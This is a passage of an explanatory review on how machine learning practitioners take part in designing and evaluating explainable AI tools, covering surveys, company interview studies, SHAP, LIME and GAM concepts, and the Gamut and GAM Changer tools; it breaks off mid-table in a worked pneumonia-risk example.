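# Machine learning experts as participants in the design of explainable AI tools

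## Why model builders are asked to take part, and the concepts needed to follow the studies

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why a machine learning model gives the outputs it gives. A machine learning model is a program that learns its rules from example data instead of getting them from a programmer. With many modern models, nobody can read those rules directly, not even the people who built them. Researchers have therefore developed explanation tools, software that shows which inputs mattered for a prediction, how the output changes when an input changes, or what a part of the model responds to. The main users of these tools are practitioners, the people who build, train, test or maintain models (also called "machine learning experts"), although public discussion tends to focus on patients, loan applicants and others affected by a model's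 decisions.

Practitioners need explanations because they have to find a model's faults before those faults harm people, and test scores can miss them. Suppose a hospital trains a model to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays, and the portable scanner staff use for the sickest patients leaves a mark in the corner of the image. The model can learn to detect the mark instead of signs of disease in the lungs. It will still score well on held-back X-rays from the same hospital, because the mark predicts the diagnosis there too, but it may fail badly at a hospital with different scanners. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. A tool that shows which parts of the image drove the model's answer could expose the mark, if the builder looks at the display and reads it correctly.

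Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations to learn who uses explanations at work. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams had no explanation tools yet, and most of them struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs. Among the remaining thirty or so, engineers and data scientists were the most common users of explanations, which they read chiefly to check a model before release. One reason organisations kept explanations in-house was that they often clashed with what specialists in the field believed, which was useful for engineers to know but awkward to show customers. These clashes arose partly because a model may have picked up spurious correlations. Most organisations in this second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice,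 so the sample probably leans towards firms that already cared about the subject.

Makers of explanation tools have a group of users close at hand in machine learning experts, but recent studies suggest that the tools only partly meet this group's needs. The conference paper *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a project. Of these, 61.8% named machine learning researchers and practitioners as an intended audience, and 52.9% gave debugging and model improvement as a goal. About three quarters found the methods moderately or significantly helpful, but this is hard to interpret because 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and practitioners can over-trust explanations that they misread. Seven in ten respondents worked in universities, so industry may differ. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language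 Processing* (2025) interviewed fifteen specialists in language software, and only four said that their explanation methods met their goals. Some of the practitioners in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) relied more on print statements, data logs and small tests than on dedicated tools.

### What researchers want from practitioners, and how seldom they ask early

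Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu (2024), in *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated*, reviewed 53 papers on explainable interfaces, which are the screens, texts and controls that present an explanation to a person. They found that when a system was meant for machine learning experts, researchers involved such experts to identify existing problems, to learn their mental models (people's ideas of how a system works), and to use their insights to make the system easier to interpret.

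Practitioners play a different role for each of these purposes. Studies that look for existing problems rely on what practitioners remember of projects that went wrong, as in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews with people who build AI systems. Studies of mental models treat practitioners as subjects, whose mistakes are as useful as their correct answers. When the purpose is to improve a tool, practitioners act as advisers, and the value of their advice is limited by how well they understand the tool.

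Nguyen and colleagues sorted the papers by the stages of an international standard for human-centred design, which run from an analysis of users and their needs, through requirements and design, to evaluation. People took part in the evaluation in 84.9% of the papers and in the analysis of needs in 28.3%. They took part in both, as the standard calls for, in nine papers (17%).

The high figure for evaluation cannot be generalized to XAI as a whole, because the survey included only papers with at least one user study. By two counts of the wider literature, most explanation methods are published without being tested on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of academic papers and found 18,254 on XAI, of which 128 (0.7%) tested an explanation method with people. That figure is rough,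 because the search detected a user study only if the title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Moshkovitz and colleagues found a share of 11% among 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. They used a language model to classify the papers, and its answers matched their own in 88% of 25 spot checks.

Machine learning experts were involved early less often than the survey by Nguyen and colleagues suggests. They write that 33.3% of their surveyed publications used participants with machine learning expertise in the analysis stage, but their table shows that this is five of the fifteen papers that had an analysis stage, or about 9% of all 53. Across all stages, the table lists such participants in eleven papers. Nguyen and colleagues also cite five works as examples of the three purposes, but the table places three of these only under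 evaluation or production.

The survey covers only the Association for Computing Machinery's library up to May 2022, before chatbots based on large language models came into wide use. It also excludes informal consultation and studies in which researchers draw on their own experience. Excluding those studies matters most for practitioners, because many people who write explanation tools are practitioners themselves and may feel that they know users' needs from their own experience.

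A later and broader review, *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025), gives a similar picture. The reviewers searched three databases for work from 2013 onwards and kept 146 papers, again only those with a user study. They counted 48 interfaces for domain experts such as physicians, 38 for non-experts, 22 for AI experts and 21 with no specified audience. These add up to 129, so some papers have no entry. The counts describe whom an interface is for, not who helped to design it, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier survey's figures. Cappuccio and colleagues suggest that AI experts may receive fewer interfaces because they already know AI systems well. This guess fits poorly with the large share of experienced users who could not tell a good explanation from a bad one.

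Nguyen and Zhu (2022) argue in *Towards Better User Requirements* that when people join only at the end of the design process, researchers have already fixed the design by intuition, and users merely approve or reject it. They had lay users in mind, but the argument also applies to experts: an evaluation can show that a tool works badly, but seldom that its makers should have built a different one. They concede that early research may yield little, because most people have seen too few explanations of AI systems to say what they want from one. Practitioners have usually seen more, which is a reason to expect more useful answers from them.

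### Models that people can read, and explanations for the rest

A glassbox model is simple enough in form for a person to read directly. One that matters a good deal in work with practitioners is the generalized additive model, or GAM. Its output is a sum of curves, each of which depends on one feature, that is, one input:

prediction = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is a constant, x₁ to xₚ are the features, and training determines the shape of each curve f. For example, a model of hourly rentals in a city bicycle scheme might have temperature and rainfall as its features and a constant of 120. If the temperature curve adds 45 at 20 °C and the rainfall curve subtracts 30 at 2 mm of rain, the model predicts 120 + 45 − 30 = 135 rentals. If the rainfall curve adds 10 in a dry hour, the prediction at 20 °C becomes 175. This difference of 40 is the same at every temperature. The two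 curves and the constant are the entire model, so someone who can see them can inspect all of it. If the temperature curve plunges at 31 °C and recovers at 32 °C, they can see the dip and ask whether a week of bad data caused it. However, a plain GAM cannot express that rain deters cyclists more in winter than in summer unless its builder adds a term for that pair of features.

When the model predicts a yes or a no, the curves usually add up on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of yes and the probability of no. Raising the sum from 0 to 1 moves the probability of yes from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 3 to 4 moves the probability only from 0.95 to 0.98. A hurried reader can easily miss that equal heights on the chart do not mean equal changes in probability.

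Neural networks, and models that combine hundreds of decision trees, cannot be read directly in this way, so a separate method computes a post-hoc explanation after training. The explanation may be local, accounting for a single prediction, or global, summarising the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. A GAM's curves are the model itself, but a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and may misrepresent it, so someone has to check it. Many post-hoc methods produce attributions, which are scores for how much each feature, or each part of an image, contributed to an output. Among Moshkovitz and colleagues' 34 respondents, 70.6% had used an attribution method.

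SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations) is one of the most popular of these. It borrows from cooperative game theory a rule for dividing a group's winnings among the players, and treats the features as players and the prediction as the winnings. To estimate the output without a certain feature, the method typically fills the gap with values from other records and averages the results. Suppose that a model predicts whether a borrower will default, from two features A and B. With neither feature known, the average prediction, or baseline, is 0.30. With A alone it is 0.50, with B alone 0.40, and with both 0.80. How much credit A deserves depends on whether it joins first or second, so SHAP takes the average over both orders:

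| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A joins first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| B joins first | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

In general, with n features and v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are known, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders and P is the set of features that come before i in the order. Twenty features already give more than a million possible sets, which is why software generally approximates the sum or exploits the structure of the model.

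The two values add up to 0.50, the distance from the baseline of 0.30 to the prediction of 0.80. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of machine learning in surgery, describes this additivity as a key property of SHAP. A reader who sees 0.30 next to A may wrongly conclude that without A the prediction would fall by 0.30, to 0.50. It would fall to 0.40. A and B together raise the output by 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits this joint effect evenly between them without marking it as joint. The value also applies only to the model's output, not to what would happen in the world if the borrower changed A.

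LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one prediction by making many slightly altered copies of the input, recording the model's output for each, and fitting a simple model to the results. The copies closest to the original count most in the fit. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation. They apply only to inputs close to the original, and they depend on how the user chose to alter the copies.

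A saliency map is an attribution for images, shown as a coloured overlay that marks the pixels or regions with the most influence on the output. Grad-CAM, a common method, produces one from the inner layers of an image-recognition network. The overlay shows which regions mattered but not which of their properties did, so a bright patch on a wolf's back could mean that the model relied on the fur, the colour or the snow behind it.

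### Mental models, and how researchers get at them

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define a user's mental model as, in essence, their understanding of the AI system. They say users form a first version from instructions and revise it with experience, which can include the system's explanations. A good mental model should then lead to better performance and appropriate trust. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) adds that a good model lets the user interpret, predict and mentally simulate what the system does, and know its limits.

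A practitioner using an explanation tool has at least two mental models, one of the machine learning model and one of the tool, and one can be wrong while the other is right. Someone who thinks the 0.30 for feature A means the prediction would fall by 0.30 without it may understand the lending model well but misunderstand SHAP. Nguyen and Zhu recommend comparing the user's mental model with how the system works, and for explanation tools that comparison has to cover both the machine learning model and the tool.

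Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers infer it from what people say and do. The most open method is thinking aloud, in which participants voice their thoughts while they work and the researcher listens for assumptions. This reveals ideas that a questionnaire would miss, although people leave out whatever they do without thinking. A stricter method is to show participants a new case and ask them to predict what the AI model will output, as in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), a study of explanations for a system that recognises activities in video. The answers are easy to score as right or wrong, but a participant can answer correctly even with a wrong mental model.

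Asking people to describe a chart in their own words lies somewhere in between. Shown the temperature curve of the bicycle model, one participant might say that the model adds 45 rentals at 20 °C, and another that warm weather makes people cycle. The second answer turns a statement about the model into a claim about causes in the world, which a prediction question might not have revealed. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) combines prediction questions, free-text questions and factual questions about terms to capture understanding at several depths. It also notes that existing questionnaires are specific to their setting and that the field appears to have no shared guidelines for writing them, so scores from different studies can rarely be compared.

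Hoffman and colleagues distinguish all this from satisfaction, the degree to which people feel that they understand. That feeling can mislead. Suh and colleagues cite research in which domain experts were vastly overconfident about explanation methods they had helped to make. According to the proposal for *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a research workshop, generative systems and agents are opaque, adapt over time and increasingly act on a user's behalf across files and applications, which may make mental models harder both to form and to elicit.

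### What each kind of study can show

In an interview, practitioners describe their work while they are not doing it. Interviews are the best way to learn about things that laboratory tasks don't include, such as who asks for explanations, what a manager or regulator will accept, and which faults came up last year. But the evidence consists of memories and opinions, and practitioners may believe that they always check the data first when they don't.

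Contextual inquiry closes part of that gap because the researcher watches and questions people while they do a realistic task. If participants skip the global charts and go straight to a prediction that looks odd, the researcher can see this and ask why. The samples are small and there is usually no comparison group, so the method can reveal a habit and the reasons for it, but not how common it is or whether a different tool would have changed it.

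When the tool that researchers want to ask about does not exist yet, they may build a design probe, a working prototype meant for learning how people think and work rather than for sale. A probe gives practitioners something concrete to respond to, which helps because people cannot describe explanations they have never seen. Researchers can see what questions practitioners ask of a model once they have the means, and which functions they find lacking. Participants' enthusiasm for the prototype is weaker evidence, because they are often polite and its builders may be in the room.

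To learn whether a tool makes a difference, researchers need a controlled experiment, in which comparable groups, or the same people in turn, do a task with and without the tool while everything else stays as equal as possible. Researchers often use a planted defect, a deliberate fault in the data or the model, so that they know what participants should find and can count who found it. An effect seen under these conditions probably comes from the tool. But the task is short and artificial, the participants did not build the model, and the result alone does not explain why people succeeded or failed.

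Controlled experiments are the most common type of study in the review by Cappuccio and colleagues, which includes 53 of them, 28 interview studies, 18 studies with user observation and four with focus groups. Calling a study a controlled experiment does not guarantee its quality. Among the 128 papers with human tests that Suh and colleagues examined, 13 did not report how many people took part. In many evaluations, researchers simply asked participants whether they found an explanation explainable, or compared it with an alternative that had obvious errors.

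## Interviews in companies: what practitioners want explanations for

Interviews with professional model builders suggest that much of their need for explanations comes from their colleagues. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people at 20 companies about interpretability, which covered almost any effort to understand a model or get others to understand it. Seventeen were data scientists or machine learning engineers, two were software engineers who built interpretability infrastructure, two were product managers and one was a user-experience researcher. Their models assessed business loans, ranked advertisements, predicted deaths in hospital and monitored oil pumps.

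The interviews lasted 52 minutes on average. The researchers started with acquaintances in industry, asked them to suggest others, and invited people who had encountered interpretability problems or had to explain their models to others. The interviews can therefore show what these problems look like, but not how many practitioners have them.

### Builders, breakers and consumers

Hong and colleagues distinguish three roles. Model builders design, develop and test models and connect them to a company's data systems. Model breakers know the subject, the business or the law well enough to notice when a model goes wrong, though they may know little about machine learning. Physicians, product managers and auditors often fill this role. Model consumers, such as a bank's loan staff, use the models' output. One person can fill several roles.

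Interpretability work begins before a model exists. Builders in finance choose features together with business analysts so that the inputs make sense to people who know the trade. One data scientist asked business staff what they thought drove the outcome, then went through the available variables with them. In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors write a "model white paper" in which they explain each feature and argue that using it carries no legal risk. A data engineer at a bank described having to convince its risk officer that a model was needed and would not introduce bias.

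Once they have prototypes, builders look at single cases, features and whole models. For single cases, they collect examples for which a breaker knows the right behaviour and check whether the model agrees. Many had tried LIME and SHAP for this but were often uneasy about them. One said that LIME gave him very different results from run to run, depending on the random seed and the features. His complaint is plausible, because LIME draws its altered copies of the input at random. He found SHAP consistent but was not sure that this was good enough, since its values are still estimates.

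A consultant who ranked features by importance found the top ones banal. He started to see, around the fifth or sixth feature, new things that the business could influence. Builders also compare many old and new versions of a model, but Hong and colleagues found no established method or common tools for this.

After release, a fault may lie outside the model. A lead data scientist recalled asking a colleague to look over all the parameters before the team connected a model to the company's systems. The colleague replied that they could just use the ones from last time. When something later goes wrong, the team has to work out whether the model or the surrounding software caused the problem, then find the right person to fix it. An attribution chart helps little with this because it takes the model and its inputs as given.

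Explanations also become part of daily business at this stage. When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the bank's representative needs a reason to give the customer. Representatives also want to grant more loans, so they look for changes that would turn a refusal into an approval. One interviewee said they were often more curious about a refusal than the customer was.

### Comparing mental models

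Researchers usually treat interpretability as a match between one person's mental model and the machine learning model. Hong and colleagues argue that in companies it also involves comparing different people's mental models. Model builders try to find out what domain experts and end users expect of a model, and compare this with their own understanding of how it behaves.

The clearest episode came from the head of machine learning at an internet company, who oversaw more than fifty models. She said that her team's critical insight was that many of the users' expectations could take the form of shape constraints, which are rules about how a feature may affect the output. Monotonicity is one such rule. If x is the feature and z stands for all the other inputs, it requires that

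f(x′, z) ≥ f(x, z) whenever x′ ≥ x.

In a GAM, this means that the feature's curve can rise or stay flat but never fall. Her example used a student's grade average and score on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. She could guarantee to users that a higher value of either would never count against anyone. Users did not have to understand the whole model, and she said they trusted it more with this guarantee.

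A model that meets this guarantee could still give the LSAT far too much weight. The users' expectation may also be wrong. The consultant mentioned above used the word "superstition" for things that a client firmly believed but that were not true. The head of machine learning said that if a constraint badly hurts accuracy, one has to ask why, and that she lacked good tools for finding out.

When a person and the model disagree, someone has to decide which is mistaken. Hong and colleagues observe that builders tend to decide by their own idea of the correct answer. This gives builders a good deal of power over the comparison, and the interviews include no check on how often they were right.

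Nearly everyone interviewed spoke of the need to gain trust in a model, and many said that persuading others often came first. A data scientist in finance gave audit, legal and compliance staff plots and information to pass on to their superiors. As they gradually came to trust his work, his team gained more freedom over which types of model it could use and how closely it had to monitor them.

Trust between colleagues can make it easier to use a good model, but it's not evidence that the model is good. A few participants implied that an explanation could reassure people as a sign of due diligence, whether or not it explained any given decision. The user-experience researcher worried that people trust AI because everyone around them seems to, and then base further assumptions on that trust.

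### Which questions arise when

Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Who needs to know what, when?*, looked more closely at timing. In August and September 2019 they interviewed 30 employees of one large technology and consulting company ("TechCorp"). All 30 had worked on a project with text data and had explained to someone else how such systems work. They included researchers, data scientists, product managers, designers and technical strategists. Many shared their screens to show the slides, papers or dashboards they had used, so the interviewers didn't have to rely on participants' memories alone.

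| Stage | Who asks | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Developers and researchers | Why the model gives a certain output, what features of language it has learned, how results change with the dataset |
| Proof of concept | Clients, their subject experts and legal teams | What data the model learned from and whether it resembles their own, roughly how it works, whether it meets privacy rules |
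| In use | Clients and business users | Why an output differs from what they expected, and what they can do about it |

The researchers did not interview any clients, so the clients' questions are those that TechCorp's staff remembered.

During a proof of concept, the staff had to learn how much detail their listeners could use. A researcher who worked with medical experts began with a diagram of the model and even some equations, but after a few weeks her team showed only examples. The audience could also change during a project. One client first put its data science team in charge of a model, and later IT staff with little experience of AI took over.

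Once a system is in use, people often ask questions because an output differs from what they expected. One service produced lists of leading specialists in a medical field, and customers complained when names they expected were missing. The error was in the step that decides which records refer to the same person. A strategist said that explanations help distinguish a model's mistakes from decisions that people merely disagree with.

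Clients also asked whether they could change the factor an explanation identified. One data scientist gave the example of the number of dependents on a loan application. It may strongly affect the model's output, but nobody can act on it. SHAP and LIME do not indicate which features a business can change.

A product manager showed business users a LIME chart with percentages. The users found it confusing because the numbers did not add up to the model's confidence rating, and they asked for a text summary instead. This mismatch can occur because the weights of LIME's simple model need not add up to the original model's confidence. A text summary is easier to read, but it leaves out the figures that revealed the mismatch.

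Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that some people withheld explanations. Some of them feared giving away proprietary technology. A researcher who analysed a workplace forum to predict employees' engagement warned that an explanation could reveal who had written what.

### Experts who remain intermediates

Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues (2023), in *From Discovery to Adoption*, studied 18 practitioners who worked with text at a large technology company. Although their tasks varied, the practitioners had nearly identical difficulties with explanation methods. These difficulties arose from how they framed the problem, the social nature of the investigations, and the lack of standard practices across teams with different functions.

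The researchers then showed early design probes to seven practitioners and concluded that people who called themselves experts were "perpetual intermediates", a term from interaction design for users who soon stop being beginners but never master a program. Ashtari and colleagues argue that such people can benefit from regular teaching about explanation methods within their existing tools and tasks, however much experience they have with models, analysis tools or the methods themselves.

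Seven people's responses to early designs are weak evidence for a claim about experts in general, but the claim is consistent with the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which many experienced users did not know how to check an explanation. If the claim is true, toolmakers can't rely on users' ratings of their own expertise to decide who needs guidance. Researchers who use questionnaires to recruit experts for a study have the same problem.

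### From a task analysis to a list of wanted explanations

In *How to explain it to data scientists?*, Degen, Min and Nagaraja (2025) of Siemens asked practitioners about a system that did not exist yet, whereas the studies above asked about past work. They imagined software that would generate, deploy and maintain machine learning models with little help from a data scientist, who would mostly accept or reject its proposals and would need explanations to do so.

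The team consisted of two data scientists and a specialist in human-centred AI. They began with a task analysis, which breaks a job into goals and tasks, and identified three tasks: defining the objectives, selecting a combination of dataset, model and parameters, and maintaining the model in operation. The first needs no explanation, because the data scientist enters the objectives. For the other two, the system proposes an outcome, and the team asked what a data scientist would need to see to understand how and why the system reached it, whether it is valid, and how well it will work in future.

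Their answers became the boxes in two diagrams. For example, to explain how the system selects a combination, they listed four steps: find all combinations that meet the objectives, score them, sort them by score and take the highest. The diagram therefore had boxes for the objectives, test results, results in a production-like environment and an overall ranking. Degen and colleagues call such a diagram a "mental model for explanations", though it is closer to a specification of what a tool should display than to anyone's internal picture of a system.

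Between August and December 2024, twelve Siemens employees with 3 to 36 years of industrial experience reviewed the diagrams in interviews of one to two hours. The team asked them what was missing, what was unnecessary and what should move. Five wanted the system to separate constraints, which a model has to satisfy, from objectives, which it should meet as well as possible. Others wanted to know how balanced a dataset is, or to see interim results that would let them drop unpromising combinations early. For maintenance, one wanted to see patterns such as a score that falls every Monday morning between six and nine. Another asked for the cost of a repair, the expected downtime and the cost of doing nothing.

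The revised diagrams are larger, with much more detail inside the boxes. The model selection diagram grew from four main boxes to five, and the maintenance diagram from four to seven. Degen and colleagues had asked participants what to remove, but the feedback they report includes requests to add, rename and rearrange items, and none to remove any. Asking for another item took little effort, and nobody had to find an answer in the resulting display under time pressure.

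In January 2025 the same twelve people saw the revised diagrams with mock-up screens. They chose which boxes would help with each of five purposes: understanding the reason for an outcome, comparing outcomes, judging accuracy, predicting effectiveness, and trust. Each box could receive up to 60 votes, one per person for each purpose. The ranked list of candidate models received 36 and the ranked list of repair actions 41. Participants ranked understanding the reason as the most important purpose on average, with a mean rank of 2.2, where 1 is best. Three participants saw no value in the accuracy purpose and two saw none in trust. One of these two said selecting an outcome is an objective task.

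Degen and colleagues conclude that explanations for data scientists should form a causal story, but the votes do not support this. A participant in the first round had asked for a causal chain that runs from context to symptom, root cause and action. The team added a box for it, which received only 7 of 60 votes. Participants may have seen the chain as a way to arrange the other boxes and not as content in its own right, in which case the low count is little evidence against the conclusion.

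Eleven of the twelve participants agreed that the content would help a data scientist make a confident decision. This is weak support, because they were judging a design they had helped to revise, as Degen and colleagues acknowledge. They also claim, after comparing the diagrams' content, that revision significantly improved the diagrams' quality. They asked the same question about confident decisions in the first round of interviews, so they could have compared ratings before and after the revision, but they report ratings only for the revised version.

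### Which needs recur

Several needs recur in the three studies that describe in detail what people want to know (Hong et al., Dhanorkar et al. and Degen et al.). No need appears in the same form in all four studies, partly because the researchers asked different questions.

Practitioners' most concrete request is for information about data. Hong and colleagues' interviewees wanted help finding faults in data before training. TechCorp's clients asked what data a model had learned from, and the Siemens participants wanted to know how balanced each dataset was and where it came from. SHAP, LIME and saliency maps start from a trained model and an input, so they provide this information only indirectly.

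Practitioners in all three studies also compare models, choosing between candidates or between an old version and a new one, but most explanation methods describe one model at a time. Another recurring wish is to trace a fault in operation back to its cause, which may lie in hardware, software or a changed environment. Finally, people want explanations they can act on, whether by retraining a model, granting a loan or sending someone to repair a machine.

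The need to explain models to colleagues is central in Hong and colleagues' interviews and at TechCorp, and Ashtari and colleagues trace many difficulties to the social side of the work. At Siemens, only one participant came close to raising this need, saying they would have discussed repairs with an expert in the application. This may reflect the question participants were asked rather than how they work. The team asked each of them what a data scientist needs to see on a screen, which gave them little reason to mention colleagues.

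Trust came up with nearly everyone Hong and colleagues interviewed, but at Siemens three people ranked it first and two others rejected it. Only staff at TechCorp, who served outside clients, reported worrying about revealing too much. The case for continual teaching comes from Ashtari and colleagues, though a product manager at TechCorp also complained about AI's steep learning curve.

### What people ask for and what helps them

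All four studies rest largely on what practitioners said, and there is reason to think this differs from what would help them. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment in which simpler, more transparent models did not necessarily give people better mental models, and transparency may even have made it harder for them to correct wrong predictions. Interviewees who sincerely ask for a more transparent model may not know that it might not help them.

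Practitioners can also misjudge how other people will interpret explanations. A physician who worked on hospital models was at first reluctant to show explanations because he feared that readers would mistake a correlated sign for a cause. He changed his mind after concluding that doctors know that treating a fast heart rate does not cure the disease behind it. He may be right, but he did not describe testing this by showing doctors an explanation and recording what they concluded from it.

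Who attends an interview can also affect its results. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, two researchers attended every session to guard against one listener's bias. At Siemens, the team recruited participants through its personal network, and all three team members took part in the interviews. Participants therefore judged the diagrams in front of the people who had drawn them, which makes frank criticism harder, although the long list of requests suggests that they did not hold back entirely.

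Hong and colleagues chose interviews over observation to reach more industries, and they recommend observational studies to corroborate their results. Degen and colleagues likewise say a usability test would show whether the content they identified is effective. Researchers can also use interviews to design stricter tests. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, used pilot interviews to choose six data problems for a study of what data scientists notice, and other researchers used practitioners' accounts of conflicting explanations to develop measures of disagreement.

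## Gamut and GAM Changer: exploring an additive model, then editing it

Gamut is a design probe for generalized additive models, which are glassbox models whose output is a sum of curves. Hohman, Head and colleagues (*Gamut*, 2019) built it to learn how professional data scientists make sense of a model when they can explore it freely. They started by surveying the literature and interviewing four senior machine learning researchers and five practitioners, collecting questions that a person should be able to ask a model. From these questions they derived six capabilities for an explanation tool, illustrated here with a model that predicts house prices.

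| Capability | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Explain one prediction | Which features led to this house's predicted price of $250,000? |
| Compare predictions | What distinguishes these five houses in one neighbourhood? |
| Answer "what if" questions | How would the price change with an extra bedroom? |
| Find similar cases | Which other houses have similar features, a similar price, or both? |
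| Locate regions of error | Can I trust a price of $400,000 for a new house if the model learned mostly from older, cheaper ones? |
| Rank the features | Does it make sense that floor area, year built and location matter most? |

All nine interviewees were already interested in interpretability, and Hohman and colleagues don't claim the list is complete. It leaves out comparing versions of a model and tracing a fault in operation, both of which came up repeatedly in the company interviews.

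The researchers chose GAMs partly because a user only needs to know how to read a line chart. A GAM's curves also explain both the whole model and each prediction, so the researchers could see which kind of explanation participants used.

### Two houses with almost the same price

Gamut's screen has three linked parts: the feature curves, a chart that breaks down a single prediction, and a table of the data. Suppose a user wants to know how a house's overall quality rating affects the model's prediction. She picks this feature from a list ranked by importance, and its curve appears above a histogram of the ratings. Most houses are rated between 5 and 8, so she knows the ends of the curve are based on little data.

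She then selects house 550 in the table. Gamut marks the house's position on every curve and draws a waterfall chart. The chart starts at the average prediction and adds or subtracts each feature's contribution, largest first, until it reaches the predicted price of $190,606. When she hovers over house 798, a second chart appears with the features in the same order and on the same scale, ending at that house's predicted price of $188,620.

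The two predicted prices are close, but the features contribute differently to each. House 550 has a quality rating of 8, which adds $22,295, while house 798 has a 6, which subtracts $14,340. Quality alone puts house 550 ahead by $36,635. Since the predictions differ by only $1,986, the other features must add $34,649 more to the price of house 798, and the user can check the bars to see which ones do. She can also move along the quality curve to see what the model would predict for house 550 with a different rating.

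### What twelve data scientists did with it

Hohman and colleagues invited 200 randomly selected data scientists at Microsoft, received 33 replies and chose 12 participants. Half had one year's experience with machine learning and the other half had at least three. Each participant picked two ready-made models, one that predicted a quantity, such as Boston house prices, and one that predicted a yes-or-no outcome, such as heart disease. They spent five minutes forming hypotheses about a model, then explored it while thinking aloud, guided by about ten prepared questions.

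In the closing interviews, nearly all participants described using explanations to tell stakeholders which features were predictive. Many also used models to learn about a large dataset, which one called "a data digging process". A few wanted to find and remove features that could identify customers. One participant said he starts with simple models to learn how the features influence one another before moving to complex ones.

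Every participant used both the curves and the single predictions, often moving back and forth. The least experienced favored single predictions, more experienced people used the curves more often, and the most experienced combined the two fluently. One participant noticed that the many small bars at the end of a waterfall chart could add up to a substantial part of a prediction. Practitioners commonly look only at the top few features, which would have hidden this. Twelve people are too few to establish a link between expertise and preference, but the pattern is a reason for toolmakers to offer both views.

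Participants' behaviour did not always match the list of capabilities. They constantly asked "what if" questions, but each sorted the table by similarity to the selected house only a couple of times, which surprised the researchers. Some at first thought a waterfall chart described the whole model.

The most troubling observation was that participants were eager to find reasons for an explanation without first asking whether it was correct. They used the models to confirm what they already believed about the data, and their trust grew as the models matched those beliefs. Experience in a field makes it easier to think of a plausible reason for a curve, so it may offer little protection against this habit.

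Hohman and colleagues could not measure how much harm the habit does. They report that everyone answered the questions successfully, but did not plant faults, score the answers against a known truth or include a comparison group. A participant who accepted a wrong curve would have looked much like one who accepted a right one. Kaur and colleagues later tested GAM charts on planted data problems. Gamut's average ratings of 6 or more out of 7 mainly show that people liked it. Several participants afterwards tried to get it working on their own teams' data, which is better evidence that it met a need.

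### A fault that a physician can recognise

Gamut's users could inspect a curve but not change it. Hohman and colleagues report that participants asked for extra functions, such as comparing groups of cases, but they do not mention requests for editing. However, these participants had not built the models and were not responsible for them.

A model of pneumonia risk shows why the people responsible for a model might want to edit it. Researchers trained it on 14,199 patients to predict who would die, and it predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for those without. According to Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) in *Interpretability, Then What?*, the suspected reason is that asthma patients received earlier and more intensive care, so more of them survived. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to admit, it might deny asthma patients the care that had kept them alive. As with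 the scanner mark on the X-rays, a good test score would not reveal the fault, but a physician can recognise it because she knows how hospitals treat asthma.

Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer so that data scientists and domain experts could correct such faults themselves. The team included physicians and Rich Caruana, who had worked on Gamut and the original pneumonia study. One click on the delete tool corrects the asthma fault by setting the feature's score to zero, so that asthma no longer raises or lowers the predicted risk. The team calls this a conservative edit because asthma patients may have a higher risk. Researchers can't estimate how much higher from the hospital's records if nearly all of these patients received prompt treatment.

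A GAM makes this kind of repair easy because its parts add up, so changing one curve leaves the others as they were. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the tool, also reported that the pneumonia GAM performed about as well as two models made of many decision trees. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. The GAM's AUC was 0.853, and the other models' were 0.850 and 0.845.

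### Changing a curve

To edit a curve, the user selects a stretch of it and picks a tool. She can drag the stretch up or down, draw a straight line between its ends, level it, or set it to zero. Another tool makes the stretch rise or fall throughout while changing the original curve as little as possible, giving more weight to ranges with more patients.

Choosing an editing tool can require medical knowledge. In a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, the predicted risk fluctuated as the breathing rate rose above normal. Replacing the curve with a straight line would have removed the fluctuations, but also a plateau typical of children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who seldom need sepsis treatment. The physician therefore preferred the tool that only prevents the curve from falling, which kept the plateau.

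In the pneumonia model, the predicted probability of death jumped by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87. The team feared that patients just below the jump would miss care, so they drew a straight line from 81 to 87. Suppose, in round numbers, that the age curve stands at 0.10 from 81 to 86 and at 0.40 at 87. These scores are on the log-odds scale. The new curve between the two ages is

f(age) = 0.10 + 0.30 × (age − 81) / 6

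For patients whose other features and constant add up to −1.50, the predicted risk, 1 / (1 + e^(−sum)), changes as follows:

| Age | Old score | New score | Old risk | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| 84 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 19.8% | 22.3% |
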